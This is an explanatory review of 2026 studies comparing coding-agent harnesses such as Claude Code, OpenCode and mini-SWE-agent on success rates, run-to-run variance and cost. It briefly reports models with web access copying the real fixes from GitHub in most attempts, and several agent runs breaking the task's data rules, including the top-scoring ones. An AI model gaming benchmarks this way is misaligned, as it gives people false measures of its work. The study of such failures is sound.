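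A session that worked well in the morning would have seemed forgetful to a user after lunch. Sessions that people come back to are probably longer than average, so the fault would have looked like performance declining with session length. But a bigger context window or a better model wouldn't have fixed it.

Anthropic gives no measurement of the harm from this bug, but it does give one for the length instruction, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop from the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

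Anthropic took weeks to find these problems, even with full access to the model and the code. The three changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff, and the bug had already passed human and automatic code review. Finding its cause took more than a week.

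Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, and some customers doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything. Willison (2026) accepted the explanation, concluding that the complaints were justified but the models had not caused the problems. Anthropic had little reason to invent faults in its own product, although blaming the harness may be less embarrassing than admitting to a weaker model. Someone could have checked at the time by running the same tasks on the same model through Claude Code and through the unaffected API, but Anthropic published no such comparison.

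## Changing the harness while keeping the model

Later in 2026, several groups ran the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses, a comparison that could have tested the complaints about Claude Code. In most of these experiments, changing the harness moved the success rate by a few points and often changed the cost far more.

### Success rates in matched comparisons

Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?* Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file tools, long system prompts and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only a command line and never compacts, so a run ends if the transcript outgrows the window. Dickson (2026) described the first version of the study, which covered five models, in the VentureBeat article *A coding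 agent's harness can triple its cost*. The revised version adds Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and more reruns.

Liu and Han separated the 45 hardest tasks, which human reviewers expected to take over an hour, from 447 others. They could grade 445 of the 447. They also blocked the agents' internet access. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts.

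The table shows the percentage of the larger set solved by each of the four models tested on it. A second number is from a rerun with nothing changed.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

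A test may find no difference because it is too small to detect one, so Liu and Han also estimated how large the true difference could plausibly be. They computed a 90% interval around each measured difference and checked whether it lay entirely within 5 points of zero. For Claude Code, the most elaborate harness, and mini-SWE-agent, the simplest, it did with all four models, so the two did about equally well on these tasks. Averaged over the models, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

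On the 45 hardest tasks, where good tools should help most, each harness came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on the remaining model. This is weaker evidence, because a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common assumption among programmers that a model works best in its own company's harness. It used 80 private tasks, to keep out problems that the models had seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex kit. Both also ran in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many providers. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness. Opus solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, so it scored 1.25 points lower in its own company's harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6%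 in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, so it scored 1.25 points higher in its own company's harness.

These two results are much less precise than Liu and Han's. The 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so either company's harness could be several points better or worse than deepagents. The task pool was also unusual, since Arjmandi filled 30% of it with tasks on which Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its own company's harness, had different results in an earlier run.

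In a third comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Every model had a million-token window. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The paper also estimated that the task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from one attempt to the next.

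HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Arena, supports the same conclusion. According to Dickson, it ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. The harness changed success rates by only a few percentage points. However, the best combination of model and harness succeeded in 88 of 90 attempts (97.8%) on one benchmark, which left almost no room for another harness to do better.

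### Variation between identical runs

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the same agent soon diverge. One may open the right file first, while the other opens a similar file. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same harness.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, or about six tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. The total number of passes moves less because tasks that go from pass to fail are mostly offset by tasks that go from fail to pass.

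A harness might still reliably solve particular tasks that others fail. Liu and Han looked for such tasks with the two Qwen models, which had run twice in every harness. In 12 cases, exactly one harness in a pair solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five of these cases and a different one in the other seven, as expected from chance. The agents also mostly edited the same files. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap was 0.80 between two runs in the same harness, 0.79 between runs in different harnesses, and 0.74 between different models.

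A single run can therefore produce a convincing difference that isn't real. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of variation between runs, with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports from their work that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of ten runs was used. The score varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

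Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents on a single task, as a team with one task of its own might. They had the agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and scored the results on a hidden set of a million flights. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. They ran three agents with two models, 52 times each. The six combinations' average scores spanned 0.0095, while the standard deviation between runs of a single combination was typically 0.0107. If a team had run two agents three times each on the same model, the worse one would have come out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases.

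The number of runs *n* that each agent needs for a reliable comparison is roughly

*n* = 16 × *s*² / *d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the true difference. With GLM-5.3 Flash, *s* was 0.0104 and the widest gap between two agents was 0.0039, which gives more than 110 runs of each. With the larger GLM-5.3, the widest gap was 0.0067 and the answer is about 39. Few teams would pay for either.

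Repeated runs were still useful for getting a good program. Keeping the best valid result of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 (0.0091). Checking validity matters because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores.

### Combinations in which the harness mattered

Averages near zero can hide real effects for particular models. In the clearest example from Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the larger set was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses.

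Much of the loss seems to come from a limit on the length of a single reply, which is separate from the context window. Both Claude Code and OpenCode stopped a reply at about 32,000 tokens, and Qwen sometimes reached that point while still reasoning about the bug. This happened in 52 attempts with Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue in nearly all of them, and only one attempt ended at the limit. OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue, and 34 of its attempts ended on a cut-off reply. Of those, 33 failed, almost all without having changed a file.

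When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness had reached a limit, OpenCode's deficit shrank by about half, to 3–5 points. They also tested the explanation directly, but the results were less clear. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode Claude Code's request to continue on 41 tasks raised the average pass rate from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. The second test was weak because overlong replies were also partly random: most of the 41 tasks had first failed because of a cut-off reply, but only 15% of the new attempts needed the request.

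OpenCode also did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, against 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. The lead is 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. But it is the largest gap among 21 such comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. On the larger task set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

Other results also varied with the pairing of model and harness. In Dan and colleagues' test, Inkling solved 84.1% of tasks in Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, moving to the larger GLM model improved results more than twice as much in Pi as in either of the other two agents. Switching off Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. An older comparison, *SWE-Compass* (2025),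 ran five models in both Claude Code and the research harness SWE-agent. Two did better in Claude Code and three in SWE-agent.

Arjmandi's near-zero average for Opus 4.8 may conceal the largest effect of all. On the 61 tasks from real repositories, Opus did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents. On the 19 programming-contest problems, it did 23.7 points better. The weighted average of the two is

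(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2.

Shuffling the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. However, Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems. GPT-5.5 showed no similar contrast. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on the repository tasks differed by only 1.6 points. The pattern is worth testing in a new experiment, but it isn't strong enough evidence for choosing a harness.

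A pass rate also doesn't show whether the agent finished, which a developer waiting for it would notice. Arjmandi stopped any run that reached 20 minutes and graded the code as it stood. Opus reached that limit in 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents but in only one in Anthropic's harness. Of the 32 unfinished attempts, 11 still passed.

### Fixed prompts and the cost of a task

Harnesses differ in how much text they send before the model has read anything from the project. Liu and Han measured the first call from three harnesses with GLM-5.3-Flash and subtracted the bug report, which was the same in all three. The rest, mainly the system prompt and tool descriptions, was 829 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,025 in OpenCode and 16,581 in Claude Code.

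The harness resends this text with every call, and the table shows the total for an average attempt at one of the hardest tasks.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text per call (tokens) | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Calls per attempt | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Fixed text per attempt (tokens) | about 1,460,000 | about 66,000 | about 387,000 |
| Average input per call (tokens) | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
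| Cost per attempt (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Fixed text accounts for a little over half of the difference in input per call between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han infer that much of the rest is the model's own earlier reasoning, which Claude Code seems to keep in the transcript. Tool results don't explain the remainder, since a single result was about the same size in all three harnesses.

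Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

But a small fixed prompt doesn't guarantee a lower cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent made 141 calls per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its growing transcript made it slightly more expensive, at 1.02 yuan against 0.98. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost between $0.39 and $0.42 per hard task. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

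Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but it can also create a cost gap between harnesses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider read far less of Claude Code's input from its cache. Such a gap may depend as much on how a harness connects to the provider as on how it manages its context.

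Arjmandi's first published cost figures were wrong for a related reason. Some developer kits include cached tokens in their input token count and others list them separately, and Arjmandi's software counted them twice for deepagents. After correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. But 58 of the Opus runs have no usage record, so the true Opus ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those runs belonged to.

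The fixed prompt also takes up window space. Claude Code's 16,581-token prompt fills less than 2% of a million-token window, 13% of a 128,000-token window, and more than half of a 32,000-token window. A user with a small local model may therefore lose a lot of working space to a harness that takes up almost none of Claude Opus's window.

### Published gaps of more than 20 points

Liu and Han cite two studies that report much larger effects on success. In *Harness-Bench*, the average scores of six harnesses running the same models differed by 23.8 points. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a set of 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages, changing the harness moved the success rate by up to 27.4 points, nearly as much as changing the model did (29.4 points).

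Running each combination once leaves a few points of noise, too little to explain gaps of that size, but a poor connection between harness and benchmark can produce them. A benchmark needs an adapter, software that gives the harness the task and collects its code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that the harness OpenClaw, with the same GLM 5.1 model, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the spread between harnesses, so part of the spread may reflect how well each one was connected. Jiang and colleagues had similar trouble when they first connected Agentless to Gemini.

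The large gaps are still real. A harness that can't pass its work to the rest of a company's software is useless to that company, whatever the reason. Liu and Han compared three popular harnesses that already worked well, so their result applies to a choice among good harnesses and is little evidence about bad or badly configured ones. Models can also depend on the harness they were trained in. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one harness's transcripts lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

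In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each combination was run only once, and an 8-point gap is four tasks, which is about as much as a rerun alone might change the result.

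### Finding the right code

An elaborate harness might still help by finding relevant code with less irrelevant text around it, even if the success rate doesn't change. To measure this, *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) had experienced developers mark the code a programmer needs to see to fix each of 1,136 issues, and compared it with the code each agent opened. Recall is the share of the necessary code that the agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened code that was necessary.

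The table shows the results for five harnesses on 500 of the issues, all with GPT-5. Recall and precision refer to whole files.

| Harness | How it searches | Recall | Precision | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Ordinary shell commands | 0.68 | 0.71 | 47.2 |
| Agentless | Search by similarity of meaning | 0.61 | 0.35 | 45.2 |
| SWE-agent | Special file tools | 0.73 | 0.54 | 49.0 |
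| OpenHands | Special file tools | 0.73 | 0.40 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | A graph of how the code connects | 0.72 | 0.34 | 51.2 |

Three of the four more elaborate harnesses found slightly more of the necessary files than mini-SWE-agent did, but they opened many more unnecessary ones. About seven in ten of the files that mini-SWE-agent opened were necessary, compared with about one in three for Prometheus. The paper concludes that current harnesses may be over-engineered for finding code. Prometheus still solved the most issues, though it should have solved fewer than mini-SWE-agent if irrelevant text in the transcript did serious harm. Its 4-point lead is small for a single run on 500 issues. Its better recall may have made up for the extra files, or GPT-5 may have ignored them.

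The model affected the search too. When four models ran in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 read about 119 lines per search step and Devstral 2 about 12, so GPT-5 needed 6 steps where Devstral needed 22. Before submitting, the agents also had to list the code they considered essential. All four left out some relevant code that was already in their transcripts, so a better search tool couldn't have prevented the omissions. The loss was 0.18 on the paper's scale for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

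### How rarely these tests filled the window

Compaction can only help a run that gets long enough to need it. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so Liu and Han's runs with it show how often that happened. In the first runs of five models, a full window ended only 37 of 1,119 attempts, or about 3%. All 37 were with the two Qwen models, whose windows held 131,000 tokens.

Avoiding those overflows would have changed the results little. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed on 29 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and the two harnesses with compaction together solved only 9 of those tasks. If mini-SWE-agent had solved all 9 as well, its score would have risen by 6.7 points on the hardest tasks and 1.3 points on the rest. Liu and Han also removed one difference between the two compacting harnesses by setting Claude Code to compact at about 78,000 tokens with the Qwen models, to match OpenCode. Dan and colleagues reduced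 pressure on the window further by giving every model a million tokens.

Differences between harnesses are even harder to measure with strong models. Of the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted in all three harnesses, it solved 358 in every one and failed 15 in every one, so only the other 18 could show a difference.

The choice of harness matters more when the text approaches the window's limit. In LOCA-bench, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded nearly twice as often in Claude Code as in a plain loop, though Anthropic's agent kit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same tasks. Lewis found that shortening old tool results helped in a small window but not in a large one. On FeatureBench, however, Lewis's harness still fixed a larger share of the failing tests per task in the large window. That result is less certain because it was significant when Lewis compared tasks but not whole repositories.

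Liu and Han measured the differences between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on benchmark runs, which are shorter than real sessions. The differences could be larger for a programmer who keeps one session open all day, especially with a window of 128,000 tokens or less.
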